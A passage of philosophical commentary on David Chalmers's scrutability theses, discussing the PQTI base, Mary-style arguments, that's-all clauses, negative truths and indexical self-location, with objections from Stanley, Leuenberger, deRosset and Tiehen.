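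That is enough for a scrutability thesis, because the thesis concerns whether the base supports M, and John's drug does not weaken the proof of M. But the repair fits poorly with the phrase "in a position to know", since Chalmers accepts that John has an insulated warrant for M that he is not in a position to use.

Insulated credence is also no guide to what John should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an eyewitness who identifies someone she saw at close range, then learns that witnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. It is not obvious what general rule would settle the conflict between what she saw and her new doubt. Chalmers can define scrutability without finding that rule, because cr* excludes such doubt.

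### How the three versions fare

The conditional version needs the repair most. Without it, PQTI can imply that the subject reasons badly, and supposing PQTI then undermines whatever she concludes from it. The repair prevents the drug case from being a counterexample. It also allows for conclusive conditional scrutability, which requires a credence of 1 and which the slightest self-doubt would otherwise rule out.

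It is less clear whether the inferential version needs repair. Suppose Anna's judgments about some class of sentences are right only half the time. If she came to know PQTI, she would learn this and should then suspend judgment about those sentences. She could not know the true ones, so they would not be inferentially scrutable. Chalmers replies that "I am unreliable about these sentences" may be a Fitchian truth. To investigate it properly, Anna would have to reason ideally, and she would then no longer be unreliable. She might then learn enough of the base to know the true sentences in the class, though not the part that describes her as unreliable. If this reply fails, Chalmers can use the insulated idealization here too.

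The a priori version survives the drug case unchanged. M is a priori, so it is a priori scrutable from any base, even one that describes a drugged subject. Someone can assess the material conditional from such a base to M without supposing that she is the drugged subject.

The reasoner's credence in U ⊃ M should still fall if she learns U, as in the gin bottle case, but here she also has a proof of M, which is an a priori warrant for the conditional. At worst, self-doubt keeps her from being certain, and Chalmers can answer this by requiring only that a conclusive insulated warrant exist.

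### Thinkers with limits

Stanley's main objection is that such a powerful reasoner is a poor guide to what ordinary people mean and think. For Chalmers, an expression's sense is the pattern of what it applies to across the possibilities that ideal a priori reasoning leaves open. That reasoning rules out every possibility in which 77 × 33 is not 2541, so "77 × 33" and "2541" apply to the same number in every remaining possibility and have the same sense. Yet someone can understand both expressions without knowing that they name the same number, and Frege introduced senses to explain this kind of ignorance.

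Chalmers concedes that the idealization makes his senses coarser than Frege's, but denies that this undermines the theory. He suggests that the sense of a complex expression is a structure built from the senses of its parts. The structured senses of "77 × 33" and "2541" therefore differ, because only the first expression contains a sign for multiplication.

This does not help with pairs of simple expressions. Stanley's example is Schrödinger's proof that two formulations of quantum theory, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, are mathematically equivalent. Such a proof could also show that a simple term in one theory is equivalent to a simple term in the other. That would be a real discovery, but Chalmers's theory would give the two terms the same sense.

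Chalmers doubts that there are such pairs. He thinks that if someone introduces the simple name "Num" for 77 × 33, the name arguably has a complex sense despite its form. Stanley answers that Chalmers has no principled way to tell when a simple word has a complex sense. A theory on which most words abbreviate definitions would provide one, but Chalmers has given up that theory.

Chalmers's remaining reply is that there are many kinds of meaning, and his kind need not capture every difference that matters to a thinker. Stanley finds this too easy. He argues that learning that two terms name the same thing is a discovery for the learner whether it comes from a telescope or a proof, and a theory of sense should not treat the two differently. He adds that if we need finer meanings anyway to describe what people believe, we could probably construct Chalmers's coarser ones from them.

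Heck shares the worry and holds that no view that abstracts from deductive reasoning can give an accurate account of human thought. Christensen's general defence of ideals offers only a partial answer. He notes that no car can be perfectly efficient, but a car is still better the closer it comes to perfect efficiency. This is a good reason to judge human reasoning by an ideal standard, but it does not show that the ideal reveals what is in the mind of someone who falls short of it.

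The objection therefore seems strong against the claim that Chalmers's senses can fully replace Frege's. It is much weaker against the scrutability theses, because a truth can follow from PQTI even if no one sees that it does. But we cannot tell from the theses how much a limited reasoner, human or artificial, could work out from PQTI in practice.

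## The physical and phenomenal truths in the base

An ideal reasoner who starts from PQTI gets nearly all her information about the world from P, the physical truths, and Q, the phenomenal truths, or truths about conscious experience.

### The physical truths

P contains the microphysical truths, which are the truths of a completed fundamental physics about the basic entities across all of space and time, whether these turn out to be particles, waves or fields. P also contains truths about larger things, but only in the language of physics, which covers properties such as size, shape, mass and velocity. As deRosset points out, this language has no word for mud. P can include the density, motion and molecular make-up of whatever lies at the bottom of a pond, but the reasoner has to work out that it is mud.

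Finally, Chalmers includes in P the laws of nature and some counterfactuals, which are truths about what would have happened if physical circumstances had been different.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, used an earlier, smaller version of P that included only the microphysical truths and the fundamental laws. They also stipulated that anything both mental and fundamental does not count as physical. Without this rule, a future physics that listed consciousness among its basic properties would trivially imply truths about experience.

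They thought that the large-scale physical truths would follow from this smaller base. Given the position, velocity and mass of every particle in a region, a reasoner can work out how much matter the region holds, what shape that matter has and whether it moves as one body. These conclusions describe the region at a larger scale in the same vocabulary.

Chalmers and Jackson considered one doubt about this step, namely whether we know a priori that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. We cannot know this, because it is not exactly true. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two protons and two neutrons have separately. The correct rule has to come from physics. Chalmers and Jackson replied that any such rule could be added to P, and that P could even include a complete large-scale description of the world in physical language, though they thought this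 unnecessary.

Quantum mechanics is another source of doubt. Chalmers and Jackson assumed that the microphysical truths include or imply the positions of things. For simplicity, they suggested adopting something like David Bohm's interpretation, on which particles always have definite positions. On some other interpretations, the fundamental description is a wave function, and deriving lumps of matter in ordinary space from it takes further argument. If P already includes truths about the lumps, the case for scrutability does not depend on that argument.

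Counterfactuals raise a similar problem. The laws imply what follows from a given physical state, but there are many possible states in which someone strikes a match that in fact stayed in its box. To say what would have happened if the match had been struck, a reasoner must judge which of these states is relevant. She can avoid some of these judgments if the counterfactuals are in the base.

Adding these truths barely makes the base less compact, since they need little new vocabulary, but it does weaken the thesis. A philosopher who thinks that large-scale physical facts do not follow from microphysics must reject the 2001 thesis but can accept the 2012 one. So even if all truths are scrutable from the larger base, showing that they are scrutable from microphysics and experience requires a separate argument. Chalmers returns to both kinds of added truth in a later chapter on hard cases.

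Chalmers also suggests that much of the vocabulary of P may be unnecessary, so PQTI need not be the smallest possible base. Perhaps "charge" just means whatever property makes things attract and repel each other in a certain pattern. In that case, truths about charge might follow from the truth that some property plays this role. In his slides, he sketches a base of this kind, whose main vocabulary is for experience, causation, and perhaps space and time.

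### The phenomenal truths and Mary

Q specifies what it is like to be each conscious subject at each time. Chalmers and Jackson require it to describe experiences by how they feel, not by their usual causes. Describing an experience as "the experience that ripe tomatoes cause" would violate this requirement by bringing information about tomatoes into the base. Q also contains any laws that connect experiences with physical states, and some counterfactuals about experience. A reasoner could therefore use P and Q to work out how a certain lump of matter would look to someone standing in front of it.

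The main reason for including Q is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, she knows all the microphysical facts but does not know what it is like to see red. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. If she does, and if her ignorance was not due to poor reasoning, truths about experience do not follow a priori from the physical truths.

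One might object that Mary lacks the concept of a red experience, and scrutability theses concern only truths that the reasoner can understand. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin devised a version of the story that avoids this objection. Her scientist, Marianna, first moves to a room with brightly coloured walls and furniture but no familiar natural objects. Seeing the colours gives her the concepts. But she may still wonder which colour experience other people have when they look at a clear sky, and her knowledge of physics does not seem to settle the question.

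Without Q, many other truths could be missing as well. Whether an object is red or hot arguably depends on the experiences it causes, so a reasoner who could not work out those experiences might not be able to work out its colour or temperature either.

### Why materialists can accept the base

The base is only a starting point for reasoning, so a truth can be in it without being metaphysically fundamental. Including Q as a separate part of PQTI is therefore compatible with materialism, the view that the world is entirely physical, as well as with dualism about consciousness, which denies this.

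Type-A materialists, as Chalmers calls them, think that all truths about experience follow a priori from the physical truths. They hold that Mary could have worked out everything there is to know about seeing red, or that she gains only an ability, such as the ability to imagine red. For them Q is redundant but harmless, because whatever follows from a base still follows when more truths are added to it.

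Type-B materialists accept that Mary could not have worked out what seeing red is like, but deny that experience is anything over and above the physical. They often compare the case with the discovery that water is H2O, and hold that an experience of red may be a certain brain state even though nobody could have known this a priori. They need Q in the base because it cannot be known a priori from the physical truths. Dualists share this reason, but also need Q because they think experience is an extra ingredient of the world.

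Chalmers and Jackson make the same point by distinguishing two cases. Suppose that PQTI implies all ordinary truths. Either the base would imply them without Q, as type-A materialists expect, or Q fills the only gaps. In the second case consciousness is special, at least in how we can know about it, but showing that materialism is false takes a further argument. Chalmers says that he mostly defends theses that even thoroughgoing physicalists can accept, including the thesis about PQTI. The laws connecting experience with physics don't prevent physicalists from accepting it, since Q includes such laws only if they exist.

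### When two lists do not fit together

A complete list of physical truths and a complete list of phenomenal truths can still leave out how the two fit together. In *Structural problems for reductionism*, Leuenberger (2019) raises this problem for Chalmers's argument for scrutability. Chalmers divides language into families of expressions, such as the mathematical, the moral and the social, and argues for each family that its truths are scrutable. Leuenberger objects that this does not cover sentences that mix expressions from different families.

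Some mixed sentences pose no problem. If "the lake is frozen" and "Anna is in pain" each follow from the base, so does "the lake is frozen and Anna is in pain". The problem arises when a sentence uses "some" or "all" to attribute properties from different families to the same thing.

Leuenberger illustrates this with two tiny worlds. One contains only a black square and a grey circle, and the other only a black circle and a grey square. In both worlds, the full truth about colour is that one thing is black and the other grey, and the full truth about shape is that one thing is square and the other round. "Something is both black and square" is true only in the first world, so it does not follow from the truths about colour and shape together.

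He constructs a similar case for P and Q. Two observers of the same physical type each look at a different object. One object is of physical type F and the other is not. A third object is also of type F, but nobody observes it. In the first scenario, the observer of the F object has a green experience and the other observer has a red one. In the second, the experiences are swapped. The separate lists of physical and phenomenal truths are the same in both scenarios. It is natural to think that the unobserved object has the same colour as the other F object. If so, there are two green objects in the first scenario and only one in the second. "There are two green objects" therefore does not follow from the two lists, even though it doesn't mention experience.

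This example does not refute the thesis about PQTI, and Leuenberger does not claim that it does. He supposes that both scenarios have lawlike connections between the type of object and the experience. These laws would differ, since F objects would cause green experiences in one scenario and red ones in the other. Q includes such laws, so PQTI can distinguish the scenarios.

Laws solve the problem completely only if a subject's physical state and surroundings always determine her experience. Imagine a world that consists of two exactly similar rooms, with one tall person and one short person in each. Suppose that the laws give each person an even chance of seeing red or green. The experiences could be distributed in either of these ways:

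| | One room | The other room |
|---|---|---|
| First case | tall: red; short: red | tall: green; short: green |
| Second case | tall: red; short: green | tall: green; short: red |

The physical truths and the laws are the same in both cases, and in each case two people see red and two see green. Adding each person's height to the description of her experience does not distinguish the cases, because in both, one tall person sees red and the other green, and the same is true of the short people. But "two people in the same room see the same colour" is true only in the first case.

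### Possible repairs

If one room had a crack in its wall, a physical description could single out each person. Q could then include the truth that the tall person in the cracked room sees red, and similar truths about the other three. This suggests why Leuenberger's *Scrutability and the Problem of Cross-Family Quantification* mentions assuming that the world's fundamental structure lacks certain symmetries as one way to overcome the problem. Our universe may well lack them, but this would not help with a scrutability thesis about every way the world might be, since we cannot rule out symmetrical worlds a priori.

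A more general repair is to put into the base every truth that the vocabularies of P and Q can express together. This would include a single long sentence describing both rooms, the people in them and their experiences. The base would stay just as compact, because it would use no new words.

The drawback is that the base becomes harder to shrink in stages. Suppose a type-A materialist shows that every purely phenomenal truth follows from P. She still has to show that the mixed truths follow from P before she can remove the phenomenal vocabulary from the base. Similarly, even if all biological truths and all moral truths follow from PQTI, "all sentient organisms have rights" might not.

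Chalmers has a good reply to this last worry, because his argument need not be about whole sentences. Chalmers and Jackson hold that, given enough information, someone who has a concept can identify what it applies to. A reasoner who could identify all the sentient organisms and all the things that have rights could check whether every sentient organism has rights. However, the argument for each family would then have to establish this stronger claim about concepts.

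The reply does not extend to mixed counterfactuals, because they concern more than what the words apply to in the actual world. In an example that Leuenberger adapts from Karen Bennett, Ann touches a hot stove, certain nerve fibres (C-fibres) fire, she feels pain, and her hand jerks back. Suppose the base settles what would have happened without the pain and what would have happened without the firing. It may still not settle what would have happened if she had had either one without the other. Leuenberger argues that four views of the mind are all compatible with such a base but give different answers:

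| View | Would her hand jerk back with pain but no firing? | Would it with firing but no pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and firing are each enough to cause the movement | Yes | Yes |
| Only the pain really causes it | Yes | No |
| Only the firing really causes it | No | Yes |
| Pain is physical, and firing produces it only in a suitable nervous system | No | No |

Whether these counterfactuals are scrutable from PQTI depends on how much its laws include. If Q includes a law that pain itself causes movements, that law rules out the view that only the firing causes them. If the laws state only which physical states and experiences regularly occur together, all four views may fit them equally well.

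Chalmers could instead deny that these counterfactuals are determinately true or false, as he does for sentences like "the number two is a set of sets". Leuenberger answers that philosophy is full of mixed sentences, and that the thesis is much less interesting if too many of them have no truth-value. He also considers returning to Carnap's definitions, since a definition of a word can replace it in any sentence, mixed or not. But that would bring back the difficulties that led Chalmers to give up definitions. A simpler option is to add the disputed counterfactuals to the base. This requires no new families of expressions, but it means accepting that the original PQTI did not imply them.

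## The that's-all clause and negative truths

P, Q and I describe what there is, but they do not establish that there is nothing else. For example, they leave open the truth that there are no ghosts, assuming a ghost would be neither a physical thing nor an experience. A reasoner who knew all of PQI could search every region of space and every stream of experience without finding a ghost, but she still could not conclude that there are none, because PQI is compatible with a world that also contains undetectable ghosts.

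The same goes for angels, or for ectoplasm that affects nothing. If the base included a separate truth for each absent thing, it would need a word for each and would no longer be compact. Chalmers instead adds the single truth T, the claim that the world contains no more than PQI requires. In a 2013 review of Chalmers's book, Justin Tiehen compares T with the single "totality fact" that D. M. Armstrong proposed to account for negative truths. Bertrand Russell had proposed many separate negative facts for the same purpose.

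Definitions of physicalism need a similar clause. *Total Logic* (2014) describes a typical first attempt, on which physicalism is true if the physical facts entail every fact. The physical facts don't entail that there are no angels, so the absence of angels would refute physicalism, which is absurd. The article credits Jackson and Chalmers with the remedy of putting a "that's it" operator in front of the physical facts.

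### What makes a truth negative

Chalmers's glossary explains negative truths by starting from a relation between worlds, not from whether a truth contains the word "not". One world outstrips another if it contains an intrinsic duplicate of the other as a proper part. For example, a world just like ours but with ghosts added outstrips ours.

A sentence is positive if, whenever it holds in a world, it also holds in every world that outstrips that one, so that no addition to the world could make it false. All other sentences are negative. A sentence is anti-positive if its negation is positive.

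"All life is made of DNA" is negative even though it doesn't contain "not", because adding a creature made of something else would make it false. Its negation, "some life is not made of DNA", is positive even though it contains "not".

| Sentence | Could an addition make it false? | Could an addition make its negation false? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are ghosts | No | Yes | Positive |
| There are no ghosts | Yes | No | Anti-positive |
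| All life is made of DNA | Yes | No | Anti-positive |
| The tallest person is male | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The last example comes from deRosset. If the tallest person is a man, adding a taller woman makes the sentence false. If the tallest person is a woman, adding a taller man makes the negation false.

Chalmers and Jackson add the condition that one world outstrips another only if the second does not also contain a duplicate of the first. This matters for infinite worlds. Removing the first marble from an endless row of alternating red and blue marbles that starts with red leaves an endless row that starts with blue, and removing the next marble leaves one that starts with red again. Each kind of row therefore contains a duplicate of the other, and without the added condition each would outstrip the other.

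### Ways of stating T

Let "A implies B" mean that the material conditional A ⊃ B is a priori. The most obvious candidate for T is the claim that PQI implies every truth. This claim is false, because PQI does not imply that there are no ghosts.

In their 2001 paper, Chalmers and Jackson used the idea of a minimal P-world, which is a world that satisfies P and outstrips no other world that satisfies P. A world with our physics plus angels is not minimal, because it outstrips a world with our physics and no angels. They note that this account must leave minimality, outstripping or duplication undefined.

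What T has to cover depends on the rest of the base. If dualism is true, a world with our physics but no experience is smaller than ours, so ours is not a minimal P-world. T must then be the claim that our world is minimal among those that satisfy both P and Q. (T and I also depend on each other, since I describes the subject in a way that must fit only one person, and T may be needed to guarantee that it does.)

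The definition also depends on what counts as a world. Philosophers usually take possible worlds to be ways things could have been. Suppose, as Chalmers and Jackson do for the sake of argument, that God exists necessarily but that nobody can know this a priori. Then every possible world with our physics contains God, so ours can be minimal even though God exists. But a reasoner who learned only that ours is a minimal P-world could not work out whether God exists, because she could not tell a priori whether a world without God is possible.

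Chalmers avoids this problem by defining T in terms of scenarios, which are complete ways the world might be that nobody can rule out a priori. T is then the claim that the actual scenario is a minimal scenario satisfying PQI. In the example, there is a scenario with our physics and no God, so if God exists, our scenario is not minimal, T is false, and the base needs a truth about God.

As deRosset reports, the version Chalmers uses in the book is that PQI implies all positive truths. The glossary presents this as one way of stating minimality, but it is a stronger claim, because minimality excludes extra things without settling what the remaining things are like. Suppose a world contains just one ball, which is red, and the base is "there is a ball". The world is minimal, since nothing smaller contains a ball. But "there is a red ball" is a positive truth that the base does not imply, because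 a world with just one blue ball would also be minimal.

One could also list the fundamental truths, those that do not hold in virtue of any others, and add that there are no other fundamental truths. This adds the notion of fundamentality to the base and requires deciding whether experience is fundamental. The reasoner would also have to work out that the listed truths do not give rise to ghosts. She might be unable to do this if some links between fundamental truths and others are not a priori, as type-B materialists hold for experience.

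### From T to every truth

If T is the claim that PQI implies all positive truths, an argument shows that PQTI implies all truths whatsoever. It needs three assumptions, all of which deRosset identifies:

- If a sentence is not a priori, then it is a priori that it is not. Logicians call this an S5 principle, after a system of modal logic with a similar principle for necessity.
- Every truth follows a priori from some combination of positive and anti-positive truths.
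- If a sentence is positive, then it is a priori that it is positive.

Let M be any truth. There are three cases.

1. M is positive. Since T is true, PQI implies M. PQTI then implies M too, because adding premises does not remove any consequences.
2. M is anti-positive, like "there are no ghosts". Its negation, N ("there are ghosts"), is then positive and false. Since PQI is true and N is false, PQI ⊃ N is false and so not a priori. By the S5 principle, an ideal reasoner can know a priori that it is not a priori. She can also know a priori that N is positive. So she can reason that if N were true, it would be a positive truth that PQI does not imply, and T would be false. Therefore, if T is true, N is false and M is true. She has reached this conditional a priori, so PQTI implies M.
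3. M is neither positive nor anti-positive. By the second assumption, M follows a priori from truths that are one or the other. PQTI implies all of those, by the first two cases, so it implies M as well.

The S5 principle fails if "a priori" means "provable in a particular formal system". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, standard arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable in it. The principle therefore requires an ideal reasoner who is not confined to one such system, and Chalmers already assumes such a reasoner to deal with mathematics. The ghost case is easier, because the reasoner only has to see that a scenario with PQI and no ghosts is coherent.

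The third assumption is plausible if positiveness concerns scenarios, because we can know a priori which scenarios there are. If positiveness concerned possible worlds instead, we might need experience to find out which worlds are possible.

The second assumption works well for "the tallest person is male". Suppose the tallest person is a man of height h. "Some man has height h" is a positive truth, and "no two people have height h or more" is an anti-positive one. Together they imply the tallest person is male. A reasoner can therefore derive the sentence from truths about individual people's heights and sexes, plus the truth that no further people have height h or more.

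### Whether T assumes what it should prove

Including T in the base seems to assume most of what a scrutability thesis is supposed to show. The thesis is that all truths follow from a limited base, and T is the claim that all positive truths follow from PQI.

This suspicion conflates two claims that differ in the scope of "all". On the narrow-scope reading, it is a priori that if PQTI holds, then PQI implies all positive truths. This is trivial because T is part of PQTI, but it does not help a reasoner identify any positive truth, just as learning that every crossword clue has an answer does not tell a person any of the answers.

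On the wide-scope reading, for each positive truth M, it is a priori that if PQTI holds, then M holds. Scrutability requires this claim, which is not trivial. To derive "there is water in front of me", someone has to reason from molecules and appearances to water, and the that's-all clause T does not help with that reasoning.

If T is true, the wide-scope claim must be true as well. But the base may contain only truths, so anyone who puts T in it must have reason to believe that T is true. If PQI failed to imply even one positive truth about lakes, T would be false and could not be in the base. Such a failure would not make the minimal-scenario version of T false. In the example of the red ball, that version is true although the base fails to imply that the ball is red. On either version, a defender of scrutability needs a separate argument that PQI implies the positive truths. T contributes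 the step from those truths to the negative ones.

### Unseen stuff that plays the role of water

Some negative truths are much more ordinary than "there are no ghosts". Block and Stalnaker, in a passage that Chalmers and Jackson discuss, imagine that the world is microphysically just as we think it is, so that molecular motion causes everything we expect of heat. They also imagine a nonphysical "ghost heat" that causes the same effects, where either would be enough by itself. Block and Stalnaker hold that there would then be two sorts of heat, so it would be false that heat is molecular motion. Since the scenario is compatible with the microphysical truths, those truths do not imply that heat is molecular motion.

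They make the same point about water. Even if microphysics settles that H2O fills our lakes, falls as rain and is good to drink, it does not settle that H2O is the only stuff that fits this description. An unseen nonphysical stuff might fit it too.

Chalmers and Jackson doubt that this kind of double causation is coherent, or that it would amount to two kinds of heat. They also deny that the concept of water requires there to be only one watery substance. If the lakes and oceans held two such substances in roughly equal amounts, we would say that there were two sorts of water. If one was dominant and the other existed only in small pockets, we might count only the dominant one as water.

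Chalmers and Jackson's main reply is that the ghost heat scenario is another case of something added to the physical world. A world with ghost heat outstrips one without it, so T excludes ghost heat. Block and Stalnaker had anticipated this reply and objected that "nothing but" claims are not part of microphysics, since the truth of a physics textbook does not depend on whether anything nonphysical also exists. Chalmers and Jackson agree, but they never claimed that microphysics implies T. They claim that microphysics and T together, perhaps with Q and I, imply that heat is molecular motion.

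This seems a good answer to the objection, but it also shows that without T, a reasoner could not derive even the textbook identities of heat and water from complete physical information.

Block and Stalnaker also held that we reject ghost heat because it would make the world needlessly complicated. Chalmers and Jackson accept this as an account of how scientists come to believe T, since observation alone does not decide between "physics and nothing more" and "physics and ghost heat". They deny that anyone who has already supposed T needs to appeal to simplicity again. (Chalmers's more general answer, that any empirical assumption can go into the base, leads to his frontloading argument.)

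### Temperature and caloric fluid

T cannot as easily exclude the caloric fluid that deRosset imagines, which would play the temperature role better than molecular motion does. He suggests, for example, that the fluid might gather around capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. It would then explain why hot sauce and muscle balm feel hot even though their molecular motion is not unusual.

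The proof about ghosts does not carry over directly. Suppose it is a priori that temperature is whatever best plays the temperature role. Then "temperature is molecular motion" depends on what ranks first, as "the tallest person is male" does. Adding enough caloric fluid to the world would make the temperature sentence false, so it is not positive. Its negation is not positive either, because it is true in a world where the fluid plays the role best, but adding enough cases in which molecular motion does better would make it false.

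"There is caloric fluid" is also not positive. A stuff counts as caloric fluid only if it usually comes between molecular motion and its effects and outperforms the motion in the role. Adding more to the world could make such cases rare, and the sentence would then be false. A reasoner therefore cannot argue, as she did for ghosts, that the sentence is false because it is positive and PQI does not imply it.

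There was an obvious way to derive truths about the tallest person from truths about individual heights, but deRosset sees no clear way to derive the truths about temperature and caloric fluid from truths stated without those terms. If there is none, these truths are counterexamples to the second assumption of the proof.

Chalmers's appeal to the overall simplicity of the world is not enough, because the reasoner needs the more specific claim that the causal links around temperature are simple. That claim is neither positive nor anti-positive, because adding caloric fluid would make it false, and adding a vast amount of simple causal structure around a small complicated patch would make its negation false.

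deRosset considers a way to repair the proof. Let C1, C2 and so on be all the conceivable substances that could be caloric fluid. If "there is caloric fluid" implied "C1 exists or C2 exists or ...", the reasoner could exclude the fluid after all, because this long sentence is positive. But he doubts the implication, because it depends on a step from the first of these claims to the second:

- For every substance s, it is a priori that if s is a candidate, then s is C1 or C2 or ...
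- It is a priori that for every substance s, if s is a candidate, then s is C1 or C2 or ...

This kind of step, which corresponds to the Barcan formula in modal logic, is not always valid. Suppose the only concrete objects are two stones, A and B. It may be a priori of each stone that it is A or B, but it is not a priori that there are no other concrete objects.

A general description may work better than a list. One example is the sentence "something that has no physical parts and is not an experience carries an effect of molecular motion at least once". This sentence is positive because adding things to the world cannot make it false. PQI does not imply it, so T excludes it. Any caloric fluid that goes beyond PQI would seem to make the sentence true, so T would exclude the fluid. If the fluid had physical parts, the reasoner could look for it in P, just as she can look for mud.

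This repair treats the fluid as a pure addition, which is plausible if "directly" means only "with nothing in between". Molecular motion then causes the same effects with or without the fluid, and a world with the fluid outstrips ours.

But direct causation may be a further ingredient of the world, which the fluid would replace. Neither world would then contain a duplicate of the other, and both could be minimal, like the worlds with a red ball and a blue ball. "Molecular motion directly causes sensations of heat" would also be a positive truth that PQI does not imply, so the version of T in the proof would be false. Chalmers would then have to add truths about direct causation to the base, since T could not replace them. The addition would be modest, because P already includes laws and counterfactuals.

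### Properties that depend on surroundings

Tiehen's *A Priori Scrutability and That's All* (2014) develops another objection to Chalmers's treatment of T. According to the abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Scrutability'*, the paper draws on Theodore Sider's discussion of border-sensitive properties. Whether a thing has such a property depends partly on what lies just outside it. For example, all of a house except one brick is not a second house, because it is part of a larger one. An exact duplicate of that part standing alone would be a house.

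Border-sensitive properties matter because Chalmers defines outstripping in terms of intrinsic duplicates. A duplicate of a house need not be a house if it is part of a larger building. "There is a house with exactly 9,999 bricks" is therefore not positive, since adding a brick to the only such house would make the sentence false. Its negation is not positive either, since someone could add a house of exactly that size. So the sentences that are neither positive nor anti-positive include more than rankings such as "tallest" or "best", and may include much ordinary talk about objects.

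Most such sentences seem harmless. The number of bricks in a house follows from positive truths about the bricks and the anti-positive truth that no others are attached. Conscious subjects may also be border-sensitive, since a brain minus one atom does not seem to be a second subject within the whole brain. This need not threaten PQTI, because Q specifies the subjects and their experiences directly, so the reasoner does not have to use T to derive them.

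The difficult cases are those in which the surroundings might include something PQI does not mention. Suppose a nonphysical extension could be attached to a building, so that the visible part was not a whole house. A reasoner would have to rule out the extension before concluding that the visible part is a whole house. T lets her rule it out if she can find a positive sentence that the extension would make true and that PQI does not imply. "Something with no physical parts is attached to a building" looks like such a sentence. An objection based on border-sensitive properties would therefore be stronger if it described two scenarios that both fit PQI and differ in their houses or subjects, even though neither contains anything the other lacks.

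## Indexical truths and self-location

A reasoner who knew P, Q and T would have a complete account of the world, but she might not know which person in it she was or what time it was. The indexical truths (I) give her this information. Indexicals are words such as "I", "now" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where.

### Sugar, noon and two gods

John Perry made the classic case for the importance of indexicals such as "I" in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. After several circuits, Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he straightened his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making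 a mess" would have had the same effect only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

Perry gave similar examples for time and place. A professor who wants to be punctual may believe all morning that a meeting starts at noon, and get up from his desk only when he thinks it is now noon. A lost hiker may know the best route out from a certain lake but not set off, because he doesn't know he is standing beside it.

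These people lack a great deal of impersonal information, but having more of it would not necessarily let them locate themselves. In David Lewis's example, which Ball quotes in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, two gods know every impersonal truth about their world, but neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Ball concludes that what a god would express by "I am the god on the tallest mountain" is not equivalent to anything he would naturally express without indexicals.

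The gods' ignorance therefore differs from that of an astronomer who does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The astronomer could work this out from a full chart of the planets' orbits, but the gods already have the equivalent of one.

People can usually locate themselves more easily than the gods can. If Anna is looking at a frozen lake, and Q attributes an experience exactly like hers to only one person, she can work out that she is that person. But she has to start from the indexical truth "I am having an experience like this", which she learned by introspection and could not have derived from PQT.

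### The two sentences in I

Chalmers's indexical truths can take the form of two sentences, which together act as a "you are here" marker:

- I am D1.
- Now is D2.

D1 describes a person and D2 describes a time, both in the vocabulary of P and Q. D1 could specify a stream of experience, or a body's structure and its distances from other bodies. It could also use coordinates, but only if P and Q can describe their origin. D1 cannot be "Anna", because the vocabulary has no names for people.

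Most other indexicals don't need their own sentences, because they can be defined using "I" and "now". "Here" is where I am now, "today" is the day that includes the present moment, and "you" is whoever I am now addressing.

To derive "it is raining where I am", a reasoner finds the person who fits D1 and the time that fits D2, and checks whether water is falling around that person at that time. More generally, let M(x, t) be what a sentence claims about a person x and a time t. PQT has to imply

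∀x ∀t ((D1(x) & D2(t)) ⊃ M(x, t)).

The two sentences in I then let the reasoner conclude that M holds of her now.

Reasoning takes time, which complicates the scrutability of indexical truths. Chalmers calls a sentence semantically fragile if investigating whether it is true changes the proposition it expresses. "It is now noon" seems to be such a sentence for anyone who needs an hour to investigate it. Fragility is a difficulty for the inferential version, since knowledge that now is D2 soon goes out of date. It matters less for the a priori version, because if the conditional from PQTI to M is a priori, it is a priori at any time, even when "now is D2" is false.

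### How I and T depend on each other

Ideally, D1 fits only one person, and a reasoner can derive this from PQT. She needs T to rule out a second person who fits D1 in some further region of space. But T concerns the whole of PQI, so we seem to need I to state T, and T to choose a suitable I.

Chalmers treats totality truths and indexical truths together in an excursus of *Constructing the World*. There are several ways to avoid the circularity, and the simplest is to let T concern only P and Q. "I am D1" only picks out someone already in the world, so leaving it out should not affect which worlds are minimal.

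This works if T is the claim that our scenario is minimal. If T is instead the claim that the rest of the base implies all positive truths, T must be restricted to positive truths without indexicals. "I am hungry" is positive, because no addition to the world would make it false, but P and Q do not imply it.

Another option is to build uniqueness into I with the sentence "I am the only thing that is D1". This adds a small negative truth to the base but requires only logical vocabulary. Chalmers could also drop the uniqueness requirement, which some worlds cannot satisfy.

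### Pointing at an experience

Chalmers's glossary lists phenomenal demonstratives among the basic indexicals, along with "I" and "now". A phenomenal demonstrative is a use of "this" to refer to an experience one is having. Usually a description such as "the experience I am now attending to" would do instead.

An example from David Austin suggests that descriptions are not always enough. A woman looks through two tubes, one with each eye, and sees two red spots that are exactly alike. Nothing in her experience makes one of them seem to be on the left. She thinks of one as "this" and the other as "that", and wonders which comes from the left-hand tube. PQT may imply that each tube causes one of the experiences, but she still cannot tell which experience is this one. Her position is like that of Lewis's gods, except that she fails to locate an experience rather than herself.

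The example works only if she attends equally to both spots, since otherwise her attention would provide a description that distinguishes them. Such cases must be rare, if they occur at all. But a defender of scrutability has little reason to resist adding "this is D3" to the base, which would remain almost as compact.

### Worlds that repeat

Suppose history repeats exactly, in a series of cycles with no first or last. Then any description of Anna in the vocabulary of P and Q also fits her counterpart in every other cycle, so no D1 can single her out.

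The formula above still works when D1 fits more than one person, because "I am F" follows as long as everyone who fits D1 is F. If Anna is standing by a lake, so are all her counterparts at the corresponding moments, and she can conclude that she is standing by a lake.

The two sentences in I need a small change. If D1 fits a person in every cycle and D2 fits a moment in every cycle, they also fit a person from one cycle paired with a moment from another, when she is not alive. "I am alive now" would not follow. The sentences therefore have to link the time to the person, for example by making D2 "a moment at which I am looking at a frozen lake".

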